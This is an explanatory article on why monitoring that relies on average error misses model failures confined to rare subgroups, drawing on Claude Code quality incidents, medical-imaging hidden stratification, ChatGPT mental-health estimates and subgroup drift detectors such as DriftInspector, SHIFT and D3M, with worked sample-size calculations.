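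Users reported the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints, in early August, from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only when complaints became more frequent and persistent later that month. By then the other two bugs were also active, and the misrouted share was rising or about to rise. If that share had stayed at 0.8%, the error might have continued for much longer.

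### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar episode with Claude Code the following spring. In April, its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three separate changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

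| Change | In effect | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | sessions on the same models that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

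The three changes reached different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline in quality. At first, neither the evaluations nor the staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems.

Only the bug in idle sessions is clearly a failure in a subpopulation. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after a long break, to avoid processing it again. Instead the program kept deleting it for the rest of the session, and the model became forgetful and repeated itself. An evaluation that runs each task from start to finish without a break contains no idle sessions, however many tasks it has. Code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests also missed the bug, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions where staff might have noticed it. Even after users complained, engineers needed more than a week to find the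 cause. They later had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code along with the related code it depended on, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

Anthropic deliberately shortened the reasoning after its tests showed that this made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. The company misjudged whether its users would prefer better results or shorter waits.

The instruction to be brief applied very widely, but its effect was small. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, but when a broader set of evaluations was run later, the score on one of them dropped by 3%. With enough evaluations, one will drop by chance, but this one dropped for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation. If the 3% means three percentage points from a pass rate of 80%, detecting it with 80% power takes about 2,900 independent tasks for each version of the instruction.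 Averaging over several evaluations would have made the drop even smaller.

Neither of Anthropic's reports gives the number of evaluation tasks or the size of drop that would have triggered an alarm, so it's impossible to tell how much of the delay came from low statistical power and how much from testing the wrong thing.

These cases are also unrepresentative because they include only failures that someone noticed. Programmers use Claude Code for hours a day and can see when its answers get worse, and many complain in public. A rare failure is less likely to be discovered when the people it affects can't recognise it.

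### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Patients usually can't tell when an AI has missed their collapsed lung. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the standard account of how average scores hide such failures in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their term "hidden stratification" means that a category such as "lung cancer" contains distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and that a model may do much worse on some of them than on others.

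The best-known example in "Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" is pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse. Doctors treat it by putting a drain into the chest, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. When a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, many of the missed cases were patients without a drain. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, apparently because it had learned to rely on the drain. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since patients with a drain are already in care and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

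About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the neglected cases without one were not especially rare. The affected group was rarer for a model that detects hip fractures. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone. These made up 13% of the fractures but about seven of the twelve that the model missed. The model also found about 90% of the 38 fractures that the radiologist had classed as subtle, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 75% to 97%.

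Neither example involves a distribution shift. The models had these weaknesses from the start, so the reference sample contains them too. P equals Q, and a two-sample test has no difference to detect at any batch size. A shift would occur if the mix of patients changed. If a hospital moved the pneumothorax model to its emergency department, where fewer patients would already have a drain, the model's overall AUC would drop towards 0.77 even though it performed no worse on either group. This prevalence shift would be fairly easy to detect if it were large.

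Later studies have found weak spots that the usual patient records would not reveal. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that a mammography model missed more abnormalities in areas with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Density and race had no significant association with missed abnormalities, so a hospital that tested only by those two attributes would have overlooked the problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that some causes, such as slight differences in how a machine takes the image, may leave no record at all.

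### What hospitals monitor and what regulators ask for

Few hospitals are equipped to notice such failures. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, also from 2026, AI monitoring in radiology often consists of informal staff feedback, occasional audits and adverse event reports.

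The October review also describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different quarters of that period. If such a model lost all ability to recognise the disease in 1% of the patients who had it, its overall AUC would fall by about 0.002, one fortieth of that range. Some of the variation between quarters was surely sampling noise, but larger batches would not remove the rest.

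Another system in the review questioned patients by voice. It completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatments. The overall completion rate could still be high if most questions were about daily activities.

Monitoring is harder when AI reports X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers British plans to let software clear normal X-rays this way. Hospitals can then no longer compare the software's reports with a radiologist's, and adverse events are reported too rarely to be a substitute. The paper suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared images, which would work for common errors but not for rare ones. If 1% of the cleared images come from an affected group and the software missed disease in a tenth of those, only one cleared image in a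 thousand was cleared wrongly. Radiologists would have to re-read about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing even one such error.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) points out that hospitals have fewer samples and noisier data than internet companies, and that errors in hospitals have more serious consequences. One of its suggestions, which doesn't depend on sample size, is that the people who monitor the AI follow hospital news and announcements so that they know about changes in advance. If they had a list of the X-ray machines that have had a software upgrade, they would know which images to test separately. Anthropic could have used its list of recent changes in the same way.

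*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes evaluation on subsets of patients as an important requirement for approval of medical AI by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's expectations after approval are much vaguer. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is a draft with nonbinding recommendations. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the FDA's advice that manufacturers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

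In the autumn of 2025, the FDA was still asking companies and hospitals which measures they use, what triggers a closer look and how they define a decline in performance (*Request For Public Comment*, 2025). The document mentions changes in patient demographics as a cause of drift, but none of its questions is about subgroups, and the agency stressed that it was not a statement of policy. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a May 2026 review of reviews, still lists as open which measures should trigger action and how to check subgroups when correct answers are late or scarce.

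Even if hospitals were required to monitor each subgroup, they could take months to detect a change in a rare one. Suppose the model's error rate in a group rises from 10% to 20%. Detecting this with 80% power takes about 200 labelled patients from the group before the change and another 200 after it. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day and sees one patient a day from the group would need more than six months to collect the second sample. Pooling data from several hospitals would be faster, provided the same change had occurred in all of them.

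### Rare conversations about mental health

Some rare inputs matter much more than others. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often people show signs of a mental health crisis in conversations with ChatGPT. The first two columns of figures below give the estimated shares, and the last column gives the number of messages at which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would start to detect a complete displacement of the affected messages' scores.

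| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 370 million |
| suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 15 million |
| emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 41 million |

The two shares in the row on suicide are defined slightly differently, since the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. Small shares can still represent many people. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gets its headline figure from 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users.

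OpenAI calls the shares initial estimates that may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare. A filter for messages with signs of psychosis or mania will also flag many others. If 100 out of a million messages show such signs, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 relevant messages and about 10,000 irrelevant ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged messages will be relevant.

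Even such a poor filter would reduce the number of messages needed for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by a factor of 80. Relevant messages make up 0.9% of flagged messages, compared with 0.01% of all messages, so the test needs about 46,000 flagged messages. Collecting those takes 4.6 million messages in total, compared with 370 million without the filter. However, if the way people express distress changes and the filter stops recognising it, the flagged messages may look normal.

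OpenAI tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations as well as real traffic. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, an updated version of GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. If that whole difference carried over to real messages with signs of psychosis or mania, compliance across all messages would rise by 0.0065 percentage points. That rise would be too small to notice in an overall average, but testing each version on about a dozen of the difficult conversations would probably be enough to detect the difference between versions.

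The improvement in real use is probably smaller. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built these tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. This selection makes the older model look worse than it is, so a new model would score better even if it merely made different mistakes. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced by 65% the rate at which responses in real traffic fell short of its guidelines. It must have singled out the relevant conversations to measure this, but it doesn't publish how many it examined or how uncertain the estimate is.

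### Share and severity

Average error treats every mistake alike, so it moves in proportion to how many inputs a failure affects. The harm also depends on how bad each mistake is. If a group has share π, its error rate rises by Δ, and each error does an amount of harm s, then

rise in average error = π × Δ

rise in expected harm per input = π × Δ × s.

The table compares two invented failures. The units of harm are arbitrary.

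| Failure | Share π | Rise in error Δ | Harm per error s | Rise in average error | Extra harm per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common and mild | 10% | 4 points | 1 | 0.4 points | 4,000 |
| rare and severe | 0.01% | 40 points | 1,000 | 0.004 points | 40,000 |

The rare failure does ten times as much harm as the mild one but changes average error by only a hundredth as much. A test on average error therefore needs roughly 10,000 times as many labelled inputs to detect it. An operator who investigates the largest changes in average error first will deal with the mild failure and may never get to the rare one.

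Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it a rough truism in medicine that serious diseases are less common than mild ones, which would mean that average scores tend to hide the worst failures in particular. However, they also found that a model did badly on signs of joint degeneration in X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, and thought this failure unlikely to matter to patients.

One remedy is to change how the average weights the groups. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) compares pooling all cases, the usual method, with macro-averaging, which scores each class separately and weights the scores equally. In its example, a program that distinguishes three kinds of irregular heartbeat has a pooled score of 0.80 but a macro-average of 0.72, because it does worse on the rarer kinds. Macro-averaging makes poor performance on rare groups easier to see, but it gives a rare harmless condition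 the same weight as a rare deadly one.

Weighting each error by its severity would match the formula for harm, but somebody would have to decide how many unnecessary recalls are as bad as one missed cancer, and people will disagree about that by large factors. Weighting also makes the statistic noisier. With a weight of 1,000, a single chance error in the severe group counts as much as 1,000 ordinary errors, so the alarm threshold has to be high enough to allow for a few chance errors in that group.

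Severity weights don't add data about the rare group. When the weights are large, nearly all of the weighted average comes from that group, so the operator is in effect testing it alone. Detecting a rise in its error rate from 10% to 50% still requires roughly two dozen labelled members in each sample. If the group makes up 0.01% of inputs, a sample needs about 240,000 inputs to contain that many, and someone has to identify them before the weights can be applied.

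## Tests that search for the affected subgroup

An operator who suspects that some group has changed, but doesn't know which one, can test every group that the records describe. To limit false alarms among 1,000 groups, the Bonferroni correction flags a group only if its test gives p < 0.00005.

Testing 1,000 groups takes only about three times as many members per group as testing one. The difference has to reach 4.06 standard errors for 1,000 tests, compared with 1.96 for one, and 80% power requires another 0.84 in both cases. The number of group members needed is proportional to the square of the total, which is (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85 for one test and (4.06 + 0.84)² = 24 for 1,000 tests.

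The table applies this to the group with a 1% share whose error rate rises from 10% to 50%.

| Subgroups tested | Standard errors needed for an alarm | Group members in each sample | Inputs in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 28 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 51 | 5,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 84 | 8,400 |

The normal approximation is optimistic for such small numbers. With 1,000 groups, an exact test needs around 65 members of the affected group, or 6,500 inputs, which is still far below the 49,000 that a test on the overall error rate needs. Searching increases the number of labels by a larger factor than the number of inputs, because an operator who already knows which group is affected has to label only its members, about two dozen, while one who is searching has to label every input.

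The same correction works without labels if the shift changes the model's scores. If scores rise by one standard deviation in a group that makes up 1% of inputs, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all inputs needs about 250,000 inputs to detect the shift. Testing 1,000 groups separately requires about 73 members per group, which means about 7,300 inputs in total for a 1% group.

The correction accounts only for chance differences. If each group's error rate also varies by about three percentage points from week to week for harmless reasons, the largest rise among 1,000 groups will usually be about ten points, so only a much larger rise, such as 40 points, stands out.

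### How finely to divide the inputs

The choice of groups can matter more than their number. Suppose again that a software upgrade reaches five of 498 X-ray machines and raises the recall rate there from 5% to 15%. With two samples of equal size and two-sided tests, detecting this from the overall recall rate takes about 750,000 women in each sample. (The earlier figure of 300,000 assumed that the operator knew the normal rate exactly.)

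If the operator tests each machine separately, about 95,000 women give an 80% chance that at least one of the five affected machines raises an alarm. If a maintenance log lets the operator sort the machines into, say, 30 groups by current software version, 28,000 women are enough. Testing by machine splits the affected women into five small groups, and each must pass a strict threshold alone. Higher criticism could recover some of the lost power by combining the five moderately small p-values.

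### DriftInspector

*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of groups with a method called DriftInspector. Each input comes with attributes, such as a person's age bracket or the words in an email. Before deployment, the method lists as a group every combination of attribute values that covers at least a set share of the training data. With that share set at 1%, it listed 192,099 overlapping groups for Adult, a census dataset on incomes, and 26,597 for CelebA.

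After deployment, it compares a reference window of normal data with a window of current data. If a group has a correct and b incorrect predictions in a window, the method estimates the group's accuracy and the variance of that estimate as

μ = (a + 1)/(a + b + 2)

ν = μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 3).

The added numbers pull the estimates for very small groups towards 50%. For each group, the method then computes the Welch statistic

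t = |μ_ref − μ_cur| / √(ν_ref + ν_cur)

and raises an alarm if t exceeds 5 in any group. Giobergia and colleagues found that a threshold near 5 worked best on Adult for groups below 10% of the data. A Bonferroni correction gives almost the same number: 5.15 for the groups in Adult and 4.77 for those in CelebA.

To test the method, they picked a random group in each experiment and either flipped some of its labels (Adult) or blurred its photographs (CelebA). They compared DriftInspector with detectors that watch only overall performance. All of these did nearly perfectly when the altered group made up 10% or more of the data, and DriftInspector did better than the rest on smaller groups. The averages over all group sizes were:

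| Detector | Adult: drifts missed | Adult: false alarms | CelebA: drifts missed | CelebA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 15% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| DDM (overall error rate against its lowest level so far) | 25% | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| ADWIN (older against newer part of a window) | 45% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Page-Hinkley (running sum of deviations from the average) | 26% | 2% | 2% | 57% |

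These averages flatter every method, because some of the altered groups contained nearly all the data.

Window size probably explains part of the difference between the two datasets. An Adult window holds about 4,070 people, so a 1% group has about 41 members. If the model's accuracy in that group falls from 90% to 50%, t averages only about 4.3, below the alarm threshold of 5. Exceeding the threshold with 80% power requires about 73 members, or a window of about 7,300 people. A CelebA window, with about 17,000 photographs, is more than large enough.

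Detecting a change is also easier than identifying the exact group affected. In one CelebA experiment, Giobergia and colleagues blurred photographs of a group that was defined by four attributes and made up 7.5% of the test set. Accuracy in the group fell by 62 percentage points, but the group ranked 17th by t. Many of the higher-ranked groups were subsets of it, including one where accuracy fell by 91 points. After the researchers removed near-duplicates from the list, the altered group ranked second.

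A more realistic case involved 33,716 emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers trained a spam filter on the oldest third and applied it to the rest. The filter's overall false positive rate, the share of legitimate emails it marked as spam, did not rise over time. But among emails containing the word "date" or "schedule", the rate rose from about zero to more than 80%, because the company had begun sending automated internal messages that used those words. This shift occurred naturally, so there is no list of true drifts to score the method against.

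In an earlier version of the study with the same title, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) examine the delay that larger windows cause. Larger windows give steadier estimates, but the old data in them dilutes a new change. With windows of five batches, only a fifth of the group's members in the current window are affected one batch after a sudden change. They find that windows longer than five batches do little to improve the ranking of groups, but note that the best size depends on the batch size and the speed of the drift.

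### SHIFT

SHIFT, a method from Singh and colleagues, searches for any group above a minimum size whose average error has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. It doesn't need a list of groups in advance.

Which subgroup a search tends to find depends on the quantity it maximises. Suppose the error rate rises by 40 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of inputs, and by two points in a group that makes up half of them. The small group adds 0.4 points to the overall error rate and the large one adds one point. MMD compares averages over all inputs, so a search based on it favours the large group. SHIFT compares averages within each group, so it favours the small one, where the rise is 40 points rather than two.

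Dividing by the group's share magnifies the chance variation by about the same factor as the change, so it adds no evidence. For a single group known in advance, the test would have nearly the same power with or without the division. But dividing removes the search's bias toward large groups with small changes. The minimum size then has to keep the search from selecting as few as three inputs that look shifted only by chance.

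SHIFT divides the data in two. It trains models on one part to predict how much the error has risen for each kind of input, and selects the inputs with a predicted rise above the tolerance as the candidate group. It then uses the other part to test whether the error in that group has risen by more than the tolerance. Because the second part played no role in choosing the group, one test is enough, with no correction for the other groups that the search could have chosen.

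In the running example, 17 members are enough for that one test, and a half of 1,700 inputs would contain about that many. The same number of inputs may be too few for the search. The model would get eight or nine of the 17 or so members in that half wrong, and the search would have to pick out those mistakes from about 84 ordinary ones. That may be possible if the group shares one obvious attribute, but probably not if it takes a combination of several to identify it.

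SHIFT also runs separate tests for two causes of a higher error rate. In an outcome shift, the correct answers for the same inputs have changed. In a covariate shift, the group now contains more of the inputs that the model is more likely to get wrong. Singh and colleagues simulated both shifts using 8,000 inputs from each distribution, with ten features per input. The change affected only inputs with extreme values of one feature.

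| Simulated shift | SHIFT | Kernel conditional-independence test | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 56% | 26% | 6% |
| Covariate | 94% | 0% | 46% |

The kernel conditional-independence test checks whether two quantities are still related once a third is known. The margins of error are as large as 14 percentage points, but SHIFT's lead is clear in both rows. SHIFT still missed the outcome shift almost half of the time with 4,000 inputs left for testing, and the minimum group size was 5%, not 1%.

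The real cases involve much larger groups. In one, a model trained on Nebraska data to predict whether people had public health insurance was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana. SHIFT identified a group, making up 51% of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points.

The other model predicted hospital readmissions, and its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when the researchers moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. SHIFT found a group containing 42% of the new hospital's patients in which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. It also pointed to one variable, the number of emergency department visits, which had been extracted differently at the two hospitals. After the researchers corrected this, the covariate test no longer found a significant fall in any group.

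This example shows a useful diagnosis, but the failure was not hidden. Multiplying 42% by 15.4 points gives about 6.5 points, which is about the whole fall in the average. With more than 6,000 patients from each hospital, a test on overall accuracy would have easily detected the fall.

### The worst group of a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate how badly a model could perform on any group that makes up at least a share s of the data. Their method checks a model before deployment and does not test for shift, but an operator could repeat it on each new batch of labelled data.

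The user first chooses the attributes that may define a group, such as age and race. A second model then learns to predict the monitored model's loss (a numerical measure of its error) from those attributes. The method treats the share s of inputs with the highest predicted losses as the worst group. Because the predictions are imperfect, it corrects its estimate using actual losses on data that the second model has not seen. The corrected estimate is, in effect, the average actual loss in that group.

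Running this for several values of s also gives the smallest s at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable, which Li and colleagues call a certificate of robustness. If that s is 5%, every group with at least 5% of the data has acceptable average performance, up to estimation error.

They applied the method to 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. Four models for predicting the dose did about equally well, but in the worst 5% of patients the loss was up to six times the average. The researchers chose 5% because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over was about that size.

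Another test compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. All had an accuracy of about 60% on images from before 2014. One had the lowest average loss, but a different one, based on the CLIP image-and-text network, did best in the worst-case evaluation. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. In Africa, where all four did worst, the CLIP model was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. The worst-case evaluation had used only the older images, so it correctly predicted which model would do best on the newer ones, though this was only one shift.

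Small groups again require more data. The proven limit on the estimation error is proportional to 1/s, so keeping the same guarantee for groups half as large takes roughly four times as much data. The large-sample formula implies only about twice as much, because its variance grows about as 1/s, as expected for an average over ns inputs. For s = 1%, the warfarin estimate would depend on about 48 patients.

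A monitor based on the worst group can also miss a new failure if an old one is worse. Suppose one group makes up 1% of inputs and has always had an error rate of 60%. If the error rate of another group of the same size rises from 10% to 50%, the monitored error rate for the worst 1% stays at 60%.

### Detectors that react only to harmful shifts

Labels often arrive late, so some methods try to infer from inputs alone whether a shift is harmful. Detectron (2023) trains additional models to agree with the monitored model on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new batch. If they can disagree a great deal, the training data did not determine the right answers for the new inputs, and the monitored model's predictions on them may be unreliable. CALD, the detector for tabular models, works similarly.

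Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) replace the extra training with random sampling in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. In their method, D3M, the last layer of the network gives a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. For each new batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates for many batches of normal data.

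The experiments covered three shifts that reduce accuracy: heart patients from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and tissue images from Camelyon17. The false-alarm rate was 10%, twice the usual 5%. The third method in the table runs Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's output scores.

| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
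| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| | Output scores | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| New CIFAR photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| | Output scores | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Tissue images | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| | Output scores | 16% | 38% | 87% |

These results are impressive for 50 inputs, although D3M's power on the heart data varied by about 30 percentage points between runs. D3M also needs no access to the training data after deployment, which matters in hospitals. D3M raised few alarms on hospital records where the data changed over several years but the model's performance hardly did.

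In the benchmark tests, however, every input in the batch came from the shifted distribution. Suppose the maximum disagreement rate is normally 5% and rises to 30% on affected inputs. In a batch of 50, the expected number of disagreements rises from 2.5 to 15 if all the inputs are affected, but only to 2.6 if 1% are. The disagreement rate is also an average over all inputs, so if the 1/π² rule applies, a test that needs 50 inputs when all are affected would need 500,000 when 1% are.

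The theory behind D3M gives a more specific warning. Nguyen and colleagues analyse an idealised version for problems with two classes and prove that it has high power once the batch size is of order

1/(ξ − 2ε)².

Here ε is the monitored model's normal error rate, and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement between normal and new data that any equally accurate alternative model can show. ξ provably cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is at most π when the shift is confined to a group that makes up a share π of inputs. The guarantee therefore requires π to be greater than 2ε. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee covers only groups that make up more than 10% of inputs. To cover a group with a 1% share, the model's error rate would have to be below 0.5%.

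Outside these conditions the method may still work, but it can't if the alternative models can already disagree with the monitored model as much on normal data as on the new data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that power then stays around the false-alarm rate however large the batch is. Raising the false-alarm rate would detect more shifts only by flagging more normal batches too. They recommend training a more accurate model, which leaves less room for disagreement on normal data. This is sensible, but a model can have high average accuracy and still do badly on a rare group.

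### Pooling evidence over time

An operator can also combine evidence across batches. If 100 labelled inputs arrive every day and on average one belongs to the affected group, a test on a single day's data is almost useless, but a running score can use every input from that group that has arrived since the change.

The operator adds 1.61 to the score each time the model gets a member of the group wrong and subtracts 0.59 each time it gets one right, but never lets the score fall below zero. The changes of +1.61 and −0.59 are the natural logarithms of 0.5/0.1 and 0.5/0.9, which are the probabilities of a wrong and a right answer after the shift divided by those before it. Statisticians call this method a CUSUM chart.

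The score tends to fall back to zero while the error rate is 10% and climbs by about 0.51 per member when the rate is 50%. With an alarm threshold of 6.9, the alarm comes after about 14 members, or two weeks, on average, and false alarms come less than once in 1,000 days on average. Monitoring 1,000 such groups with the same overall limit on false alarms raises the threshold to 13.8 and the delay to about four weeks.

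A similar chart of the overall error rate, with a comparable false-alarm rate, would take about four months and more than 12,000 labels to detect the change. It would also eventually raise an alarm if the overall error rate rose by slightly more than 0.2 points for some harmless reason. Pooling over time reduces chance variation, but the subgroup's change is still diluted in the overall rate.

During the two-week delay, the model makes about seven mistakes on the group, where it would normally make one or two. That delay is serious if the mistakes are missed cancers. The chart also works best for the change it was designed for. Its score tends to climb only if the group's error rate exceeds about 27%, so a lasting rise from 10% to 20% could go unnoticed for years.

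Sequential testing also needs a continuing supply of labels. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* is sequential too, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that it needs the true labels, either immediately or after a delay. If outcomes take a year to arrive, the evidence from two weeks of data is delayed by a year.

### Labelling more of the rare cases

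When labels are scarce, the operator can choose which inputs to label. Suppose the records divide the inputs into ten groups, one with a share of 1% and nine with 11% each. Each group needs 28 labelled members, according to the first table. Getting 28 from the rare group takes about 2,800 labels if the operator labels inputs at random, while labelling 28 from every group takes 280 in total.

This reduces the number of labels tenfold but doesn't shorten the wait, since 2,800 inputs still have to arrive before 28 of them belong to the rare group. It also makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points with 2,800 random labels, and about 1.4 points with 28 labels from each group, weighted by the groups' shares. Sampling equally from each group therefore suits an operator who mainly fears a drastic failure in one group, but it is a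 poor choice if the operator also wants to notice a slight decline everywhere.

If the records don't identify the group's members, the operator may be able to use a filter to flag likely ones. If one in five flagged inputs belongs to the group, labelling 140 of them yields about 28 members. But the operator misses any members that the filter doesn't recognise, as with the filter for ChatGPT messages.

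### Groups that a search can miss

The groups tested in a search usually match the affected group only roughly. The table uses the earlier example of a 1% group whose error rate rises from 10% to 50%, with a correction for 1,000 tests. In this case, the closest group on the operator's list contains the affected group along with ordinary inputs, on which the model's error rate stays at 5%.

| Share of the closest group on the list | Rise in that group's error rate | Members needed in each sample | Inputs needed in each sample |
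|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (exact match) | 40 points | 51 | 5,100 |
| 4% | 10 points | 470 | 12,000 |
| 10% | 4 points | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| 100% | 0.4 points | 149,000 | 149,000 |

An attribute that only roughly matches the affected group is still useful. If no recorded attribute is related to the group, however, the search does worse than a single test on the overall error rate, which needs 49,000 inputs, because the correction makes detection harder and the search has no benefit to offset this.

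The minimum size has a similar effect. DriftInspector's 1% minimum excludes a group with a 0.2% share from the list, so a change in that group can be detected only through a larger group that contains it. Detecting the same 40-point rise takes about 66,000 inputs if the larger group has a 1% share, but would take only about 26,000 if the small group were itself among 1,000 groups on the list. Lowering the minimum adds many more groups, but the number of inputs required grows only slowly with the number of tests. The more serious obstacle is that each window must contain several dozen members of each group.

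Recorded attributes aren't always necessary. Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to the online comments in CivilComments, using a network to turn each comment into 768 numbers, and SHIFT detected falls in accuracy. But a group found this way may be hard to describe, and the search has to learn the group's boundaries from whatever members the data contain.

If a group makes up 0.01% of inputs, a batch of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no members of it. An operator needs about 510,000 inputs to collect 51 members, which takes 14 years at a hospital that processes 100 images a day.
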